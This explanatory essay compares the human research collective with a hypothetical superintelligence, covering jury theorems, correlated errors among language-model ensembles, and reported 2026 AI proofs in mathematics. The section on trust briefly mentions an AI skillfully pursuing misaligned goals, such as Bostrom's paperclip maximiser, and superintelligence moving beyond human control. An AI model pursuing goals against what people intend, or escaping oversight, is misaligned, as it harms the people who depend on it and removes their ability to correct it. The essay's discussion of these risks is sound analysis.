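# Should people or a superintelligence solve humanity's hardest problems? Trust, discovery and credit

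## What is being compared, and what would trusting either one mean?

If medical researchers might cure a disease in fifty years and an artificial intelligence (AI) might cure it in five, people have to choose between two ways of solving the problem. Scientists, companies, hospitals and governments can work on it together, as they do now, until somebody finds a treatment and enough others confirm that it works. Or they can hand the work to an AI far more capable than they are. Nobody has shown that such an AI exists, but several companies are trying to build one, and philosophers and company executives already disagree about what people should leave to it.

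The two figures are invented, but the ratio between them is plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It expects a smaller speed-up in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive, so five years for a cure may be optimistic. Most people with the disease would presumably take the faster route if it worked. The reasons to hesitate are that it might not work, the AI might do something else along the way, there might be nobody to answer for a mistake, and something might be lost if no person made the discovery. These concerns also apply to much larger problems.

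### The human collective and superintelligence

The human collective means people solving problems together through science, markets, states and other institutions. They may use ordinary tools such as microscopes, statistics and conventional software, but not an AI that does a large part of the thinking. The institutions matter as much as the people. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, use the term "collective brain" and argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others. With controlled trials, journals and a regulator, for example, a thousand doctors can find out whether a drug works instead of just swapping anecdotes about it.

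Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every intellectual task. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) covers practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A system that found drugs faster than any research team but was useless at everything else would be too narrow to qualify, as Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?* points out. So the AI in the disease example need not be a superintelligence, and some of the worries about superintelligence would not apply to it.

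Definitions of superintelligence also differ on whom the AI must surpass. Bostrom's early definition compares it with the best individual brains, and the mathematician I. J. Good did the same in the 1960s when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any one person. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark uses a much higher standard, an AI or cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. An AI could beat every living scientist one at a time and still do worse than science as a whole, which has millions of workers, laboratories on every continent and several centuries of written results. Any claim about who would cure the disease first therefore needs an argument beyond the usual definition.

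People also disagree about whether superintelligence is near. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving". He thinks intelligence itself is no longer a gap, and that the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, practical infrastructure and experimentation (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang's company sells AI, and a gap in experimentation is a large one when the goal is to cure a disease. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes superintelligence as still hypothetical, with no agreed technical threshold. The word has also become looser in politics. In September 2026, the US administration began using "super intelligence" for AI in general without defining it.

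### Three forms, one of which people might reach

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three kinds of superintelligence: a mind that thinks faster, a larger and better organised group of minds, and a mind that thinks more deeply. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a book passage about a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that rate, fifty years of thinking about a disease would take less than two days. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years would still take three years, so nearly all the delay would come from events outside the mind.

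A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* illustrates this with the claim that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That claim is an untested intuition. Einstein also relied on geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, which makes him a weaker example of a single mind succeeding without the help of others.

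A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything existing today. It does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. The definition doesn't require a computer. Bostrom thought a human collective could become superintelligent if it were organised well enough, though the improvement would have to be very great.

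Bostrom's earlier definition of superintelligence, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), was stricter. It excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than single people at many things, such as holding a conversation. By contrast, the economist Brad DeLong writes "We have it. It is us" in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025), arguing that humanity built its superintelligence long ago.

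DeLong has a good case if the baseline is a single person. He cannot be right on Bostrom's 2014 definition, which ties the threshold to what collectives can do at present. Bostrom allows only that today's humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. The dispute is largely about which baseline to use. Reserving "superintelligence" for AI, and calling even a much improved human collective a human collective, keeps the comparison clear. But the comparison should include that improved collective, because setting a future AI against today's institutions, with all their known faults, would bias the result toward the AI.

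Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could reach the same results. Over five or even fifty years, though, the differences would matter a good deal.

### Tool, collaborator, delegate, oracle

Several arrangements lie between people working without AI and people handing everything over to it. An AI is a tool when people choose the problem and the method and use the system for a defined job, such as ranking molecules by how well they might bind to a protein. It is a collaborator when it also contributes ideas and people keep judging and redirecting the work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians mean this kind of collaboration by "centaur science".

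Throughout the debate, using an AI as a delegate means leaving it both the search for a solution and the main judgments along the way. A laboratory would be delegating if it told an AI to "cure this disease" and let it choose the hypotheses, the experiments and the acceptable side effects. An oracle answers but does not explain. It might correctly name a compound and a dose, but no biologist would be able to see why they work.

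Bostrom's vocabulary is a little different. *Superintelligence 15*, a later instalment of the reading guide, describes his oracle as any AI that only answers questions, and it might explain itself very well. He calls an AI that carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next a genie, and one that acts on its own over long periods a sovereign. Both are delegates, but people get a say more often with a genie. The guide notes that the work could become very slow if a person had to understand every decision before the AI could proceed. Such delays would reduce the forty-five years that the AI was supposed to save.

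An AI's role can also change during a project. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that the company's model Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. For those parts, Claude had changed from a collaborator into something close to an oracle.

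Epistemic dependence is relying on another's knowledge without being able to check it. Patients commonly depend on doctors in this way, and doctors depend on chemists. Usually, someone further along the chain understands the knowledge, meaning that they personally grasp why it is true and can show this by explaining, applying and challenging it. With an oracle, there may be no person who has this understanding.

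### What would show that an answer is right

Some hard problems have answers that people can check once they have them. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. Finding one may take a century, while checking it means going through the steps. A computer can check every step if the proof is formal, meaning that it is written in a language such as Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read, yet Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean declared "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement. A result whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods is a verified finding, whether or not anyone can explain it. It becomes an understood finding when people can also explain, defend and contest it.

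Other answers can be tested only by experiment. Researchers do not yet know enough about the body to skip testing a new drug on patients, however good the argument for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes much the same distinction, predicting the fastest progress where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments take time. Better simulations might reduce the need for experiments, but researchers would first have to check them against results from real patients.

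Other hard problems are disputes over values or cooperation. Countries can accept the same climate science and still disagree about how much of the burden should fall on those that industrialised first. Two states can both see that a war would leave them worse off and still fight it, because neither believes the other's promises. Proof-checkers and trials can't settle these disputes. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than people, but only to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. Even when they do, people who know how to divide a burden fairly may still not carry their share.

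The disease involves all of these. Designing a molecule is partly computation, showing that it is safe takes a trial, and deciding who gets the first doses, and at what price, is politics. Success at one part is weak evidence of success at the others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and concludes that nobody knows.

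### Three things trust can mean

When people say they would or would not trust an AI with a problem, they may be talking about its competence, its aims, or whether anyone could be held accountable for the result. An AI could easily be trustworthy in one of these senses but not in another.

Confidence in a system's competence is the belief that it will get the answer right, while confidence in its aims is the belief that it is trying to do what people want. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the degree to which an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend. Bostrom argued in 2003 that great ability does not guarantee good aims, since a superintelligence could skillfully pursue the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Restricting the AI to answering questions may not remove this concern. *Superintelligence 15* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a system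 needs goals even to decide how to think about a question.

Holding a person or body to account is different again, because it means they have to explain a decision and others can correct, punish or replace them if the explanation is poor. An AI with excellent aims might still escape accountability. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The concession is notable from a company that builds such systems, though the shared limits it wants would also bind its competitors.

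The human collective also needs to be trusted in all three ways, and it often falls short in one of them. A drug company may be highly competent but care more about revenue than about patients. Societies still let it make medicines because regulators can demand its data, courts can award damages and newspapers can embarrass it. This accountability partly makes up for the company's doubtful aims. With an AI, it is harder to say whom a court would summon. The most likely candidates are the company that built the system and the officials who acted on its answer, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks that the people with most power over superintelligence be "responsible, competent, and accountable".

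The less people can test an answer, the more they have to trust whoever produced it. A proof that passes an independent checker is valid even if its author was malicious. A drug trial can show that a compound works but miss a harm that appears twenty years later, so the aims of whoever designed the compound still matter somewhat. No test can settle a dispute about values, so trust has to rest almost entirely on the solver's aims and accountability.

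### What the cure is worth, and what finding it is worth

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. (Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic".) Most of the value of a cure is instrumental. If a disease steadily kills 100,000 people a year, a cure that arrives forty-five years sooner saves 4.5 million lives. Anyone who would rather wait for people to find the cure needs a reason to accept those additional deaths.

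Part of what they might offer is also instrumental. Researchers who spend decades on one disease train students, build laboratories and accidentally find treatments for other diseases, and a society that stopped doing this might be helpless when its AI failed. Evidence could support or refute that claim about consequences. Claims about final value are of a different kind. Some hold that an achievement, a difficult result that someone brings about through their own competence, is worth having apart from its effects. Others say the same of understanding, or of agency, the power to choose one's aims and to affect what happens by acting on them. Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to be capable of eliminating disease and poverty, warned in the same 2003 paper of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

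Who would solve the problems better is a separate question from whether it matters who solves them. Someone could be sure that the AI would cure a disease first and still think that humanity had given up something by letting it. Another person might see no value in discovery for its own sake but still refuse to delegate, because nobody could be held to account if the cure went wrong.

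## How well does the human collective solve hard problems?

People working together have wiped out a disease and stopped the destruction of the ozone layer. They have also left some problems unsolved for decades after working out what to do about them. Arithmetic explains part of this record, because a group can be much more reliable than its members, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

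### Why a group can beat its members

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes, such as a panel of doctors voting on whether a drug works. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd-sized) group grows, and approaches 1.

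If each doctor is right 55% of the time, three of them reach a correct majority about 57% of the time. With 101 doctors the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is above 99.9%, because chance errors matter less in a large group and a slight lean toward the truth usually decides the vote. A slight lean toward error can decide it too. If each doctor is right only 45% of the time, 101 of them reach a correct majority about 16% of the time, so asking one doctor would be safer.

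Other questions call for a number. For these there is the diversity prediction theorem, which *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) sets out exactly:

squared error of the group's average guess = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, so a randomly chosen member has a squared error of 700 on average. Their mean guess is 110, and the variance around it is 600. The group's squared error is therefore 700 − 600 = 100, which matches a mean guess that is off by 10.

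Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this one is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any guesses but doesn't show that making them more varied will improve a group's answer. Of two groups with the same average error, the one with more varied guesses does better, but more varied guesses often have larger errors. If a fourth person joins and guesses 300, the variance rises from 600 to about 7,200, but the group's mean moves to 157.5, which is a far worse answer.

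### When everyone makes the same mistake

If all three original members used a faulty instrument that added 30 to each guess, their guesses would be 110, 140 and 170. The guesses would be as diverse as before, with a variance of 600, but the average squared error would be 2,200 and the group's squared error would be 1,600. The identity still holds, but averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares.

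The social scientist Scott Page, who named the theorem, has a formula in his lecture slides that shows what more people can and cannot fix. For *n* people, the expected squared error of the group is

*B*² + (1/*n*) Var + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) Cov

where *B* is the average bias, Var the average variance of individual guesses and Cov the average covariance, the tendency of two people's guesses to err together. As *n* grows, the variance term shrinks to nothing. The bias stays, and so does almost all of the covariance.

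Voting has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not make votes independent. Doctors who never speak to each other may still have studied the same textbooks and read the same trial report. If the report is misleading, most of them will probably make the same mistake.

A more cautious version of Condorcet's theorem allows for this. It assumes that the shared evidence helps voters by any given amount at least as often as it misleads them by that amount. Larger groups still do better, but they don't become infallible. If the evidence points doctors the right way in nine cases out of ten and misleads them in the tenth, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as more doctors vote, and the panel needs evidence from another trial to do better.

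The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a large group can also do worse than a small committee of stronger members, because adding weaker members lowers average competence even as it helps to cancel individual errors. Discussion has mixed effects too, since it gives each person more evidence but makes everyone's evidence more alike.

### A thousand copies of one model

These results also apply to AI systems, perhaps with more force, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model and have them vote. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of γ, the vote share of *n* voters is about as stable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which the correlation is 0.1 and a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Further copies add almost nothing, since the formula can never exceed 1/γ. If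 some feature of a question makes the model more likely to be wrong than right, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Combining different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the predicted figure for the majority was 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

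The "right" answer in that study was the majority view among 100 people, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still carried only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people carry four to six independent votes. This is weak evidence that people are more independent, because the human answers came from a pooled distribution and did not track individuals across questions.

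The pattern appears in more than one test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models tested were older, but if the trend has continued, improving AI models would not automatically make their errors more independent.

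Letting the copies talk to each other may make things worse. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions and then revise their answers over two more rounds. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that saw each other's answers ended up with the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers, compared with about six when each copy reviewed only its own work. Identical answers aren't necessarily a problem, since they could all be correct. But teams that shared answers did no better overall than teams that didn't, although individual copies did correct some mistakes. Mixing three families of small models reduced the overlap, which is somewhat at odds with Kohli's result for larger models.

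How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not pick out the correct answer when only a minority gave it. In mathematics, a proof-checker could pick it out, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time if one attempt succeeds. When a question has no such check, agreement among a thousand copies should not be much more convincing than one copy's answer.

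### Does diversity beat ability?

So far the members have only voted or guessed, but on harder problems they can build on each other's work. Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger claim for diversity in their much-cited paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, arguing that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals.

Their main evidence is a simulation. The problem is to find a high value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a rule of three numbers. The rule (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the points one, four and eleven steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three points is higher. The solvers take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck. Averaged over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers reached 92.56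 and teams of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem explaining the result. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer and that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated because it omits a condition that rules out ties between solutions. She found that the repaired theorem adds little to its assumptions, which already guarantee that the full set of solvers will succeed together and that the best one will sometimes fail alone.

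The comparison also depends on cloning the solvers. Thompson gives an example with six different solvers. A group of fifty drawn at random, with repeats, will almost certainly include all six. But if ten thousand are drawn and the best fifty kept, those fifty will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver. Employers don't choose staff this way. Thompson writes that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would probably divide up the work.

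Thompson also credited the simulation's result to randomness, because the teams she built with the maximum possible diversity did worse than the typical random team. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reject that part of her criticism in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, since they found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones. In their replication, which supports the original simulation, random teams of nine won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

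But they found that the losing team's supposedly best members were merely lucky, because on completely random circles, a rule that does well on one has no advantage on the next. Real experts can use what they know on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill could carry over, teams of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. That seems right. The simulation shows that a team of the top individual scorers isn't always the best team, which is a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

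Thompson's objection about clones has less force for AI. Assuming unlimited identical copies of the best solver is unrealistic for job applicants but fairly realistic for a company running its best model many times. The company can give the copies different tasks or let chance vary their attempts, but they would still share any errors the model had learned.

### What real groups have done

Psychologists have tested whether some groups are generally better at solving problems than others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of their two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. That factor was only weakly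 related to members' individual intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking did not help. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), which pooled data on 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. The larger sample favours Woolley's side, although her team had a stake in the outcome. All these studies tested small groups on short tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how a research field behaves over thirty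 years.

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project by asking on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a mathematical problem together in public. He proposed looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a many-dimensional grid. The existing proof, from 1991, used advanced methods from another field. Over the next 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof later appeared in a leading journal under a collective pseudonym.

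The first Polymath project shows that ideas from many people can combine quickly when everyone can see partial and even mistaken attempts. It is weaker evidence about what crowds can do, because most of the work came from a small number of people, including some of the strongest mathematicians alive, and later Polymath projects had mixed results. No one measured how long Gowers would have needed with two good colleagues.

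Science usually coordinates more loosely. The philosopher Michael Polanyi compared it to a market because researchers choose their own problems and adjust to each other's published results without a central planner. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, which discusses his view, adds that science also has to certify knowledge through review, replication and argument. Without these checks, a group would have no good way to drop bad ideas.

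### Smallpox and the ozone layer

A discovery is only the first step in solving some problems. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease still infected at least ten million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The campaign first relied on mass vaccination. Its staff then learned to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case, which could stop transmission even where many people had no protection. Although they were Cold War rivals, the Soviet Union supplied large amounts of vaccine and the United States supplied money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

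Protecting the ozone layer depended more on agreement between governments than on fieldwork. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

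Both successes had unusual advantages. Smallpox has no animal host to reinfect people, its rash makes cases easy to find, and one dose of vaccine protects for years. Only a few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell replacements. Still, the human collective did things that a better theory alone would not have achieved. Health workers had to persuade villagers to accept vaccination, and governments had to deter cheating.

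### Are discoveries getting harder?

The human collective may also be losing efficiency as it grows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the Cosmos Institute quotes, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. For decades, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so on this measure each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

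The measure uses exponential growth as its standard, and critics have objected to this. Doubling the number of transistors on an early microprocessor meant adding about 2,300, while doubling the number on a modern chip means adding tens of billions. Thomas Philippon, in *Additive Growth* (2022), argues that productivity across whole economies has tended to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that view, researchers may be adding as much as ever to a larger total. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but keeping the same percentage growth still means paying for the extra researchers.

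One possible cause is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. People respond by specialising, so they need larger teams to cover what one person used to know. An AI that could learn several fields at once would escape some of this burden.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to look for a slowdown in research in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), which covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on, and as consolidating if they cited both. The average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant,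 so the average fell partly because many more ordinary papers were published.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) think the fall may be largely an artefact of missing data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest disruption score, and older database entries more often lack references because nobody entered them. When they removed such papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park's team replied that a decline remains after adjusting for the missing references. Longer reference lists could also lower the scores without any change in the science. The citation evidence is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that research has become more expensive.

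Even if the slowdown is real, what AI could do about it depends on the cause. The Cosmos Institute suggests that AI would help if science needs more hypotheses and faster tests, but could make it worse if the problem is that careers reward safe, incremental papers. AI might also narrow the range of topics that researchers study, which would make their errors more alike.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

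An effective measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet the WHO estimates that measles killed about 107,000 people in 2023, most of them young children. Measles spreads far more easily than smallpox, so a small gap in vaccination is enough for an outbreak. The gaps come mostly from poverty, war, weak health services and vaccine refusal, and a new discovery about the virus would not remove these causes. Polio is closer to eradication. Governments resolved in 1988 to end it by 2000, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

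Climate change is the larger failure. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the basic problem in 1990, and governments signed a treaty two years later. By 2023, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by roughly 60%. Governments had known all along that burning less coal would help, although the science was imperfect and technical advances that made solar power and batteries cheap later made action easier. Coal and oil had many more producers than CFCs, every economy depended on them, and a country that cut its emissions paid the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else.

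## What have AI systems solved so far, alone and with people?

Nearly all the hard problems that AI systems solved in 2026 came from mathematics. Nobody had known the answers to the problems they solved, but finding a correct answer was enough to settle each one. Measles and climate change persist even though people know what to do about them, because solving them also requires people to get vaccinated or burn less coal. In medicine and in research on AI itself, AI systems' results so far are much weaker.

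### The first big conjectures

In December 2025, an AI solving a single open problem was still news. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a report by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved one with no human input, using techniques from an unexpected area of algebraic geometry.

In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which many mathematicians considered a much bigger advance. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. A large square grid with unit spacing has about two pairs per point, and Erdős found that a different spacing gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much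 better. For any exponent above 1, even 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough. The counterexample shows that for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least that many pairs.

Within a week, people had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. They must have understood the technique fairly well to reuse it, so this is the clearest case so far of an AI result helping people do more mathematics themselves.

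In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when transformations built from polynomials can be reversed. Alpöge also had a part in the year's two most famous results, on fluids and prime numbers.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers rely on them, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so such a breakdown would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer either way. The official problem description also accepts a breakdown under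 a smooth outside force, which gives the solver more freedom.

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates OpenAI's claim to have solved the problem to 8 September. Hindustan Times reports that the company's AI agents resolved a version of the problem that includes an outside force, and Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that they took 88 hours. People still chose the target and paid for the search. Hindustan Times reports that a week earlier, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve a Millennium problem, OpenAI had set a powerful model to work on a batch of problems with millions of dollars' worth of computing.

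Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for a year, and they posted papers on related fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. A dispute over credit followed, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents did without help from earlier human work. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's proof appeared correct to mathematicians in late November, but nobody had fully vetted it.

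On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, that the speed can become infinite even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate, a set of computed values without which others can't check it. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that the two had not yet released the certificate. Both Navier–Stokes results are therefore plausible but not yet confirmed.

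### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with results generated by an internal model. Many came with formal proofs, and the company warned that results without one could contain errors. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid reports that OpenAI has retracted some of the papers because of mistakes. He thinks that others, if correct, would be impressive enough for a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, but that a human mathematician could not understand most of them.

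There are thus 722 manuscripts, but fewer solved problems. The count is also little help in estimating the model's success rate, which depends on how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer along the number line. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a formula that goes back to Gauss predicts about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, explains. The formula is off by 129. The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. If it is true, then for any *x* above a few thousand, the error in counting the primes up to *x* is less than

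√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Computers had confirmed this for every case they could reach, but mathematicians could not rule out much larger errors for enormous numbers.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann expressed the idea in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … when *s* is greater than 1, and which he extended to nearly all complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine the errors in estimates of how many primes there are. Riemann proposed that all these zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½, except for some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers.

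AI came close to the problem twice before solving it. In August, an unreleased version of Claude improved a long-standing result in the same area. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of a request to settle the hypothesis itself. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author. It says that Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and a colleague studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

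On the same day as its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker hypothesis allows zeros off the line but keeps them a fixed distance from the region where they would cause the largest errors in prime counting. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see the weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he calls the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

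That proof came on 20 November, when Alpöge posted computer code and a four-page note. The problem had been open for 167 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces long extracts from the note and summarises its timeline, which covers the six weeks from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge and Claude built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had given a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument does not carry over directly. Alpöge writes that he steered the work toward combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem. These ideas led to chains of "theta lifts",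 operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain serves part of the purpose that repeated zeros served in Stepanov's proof.

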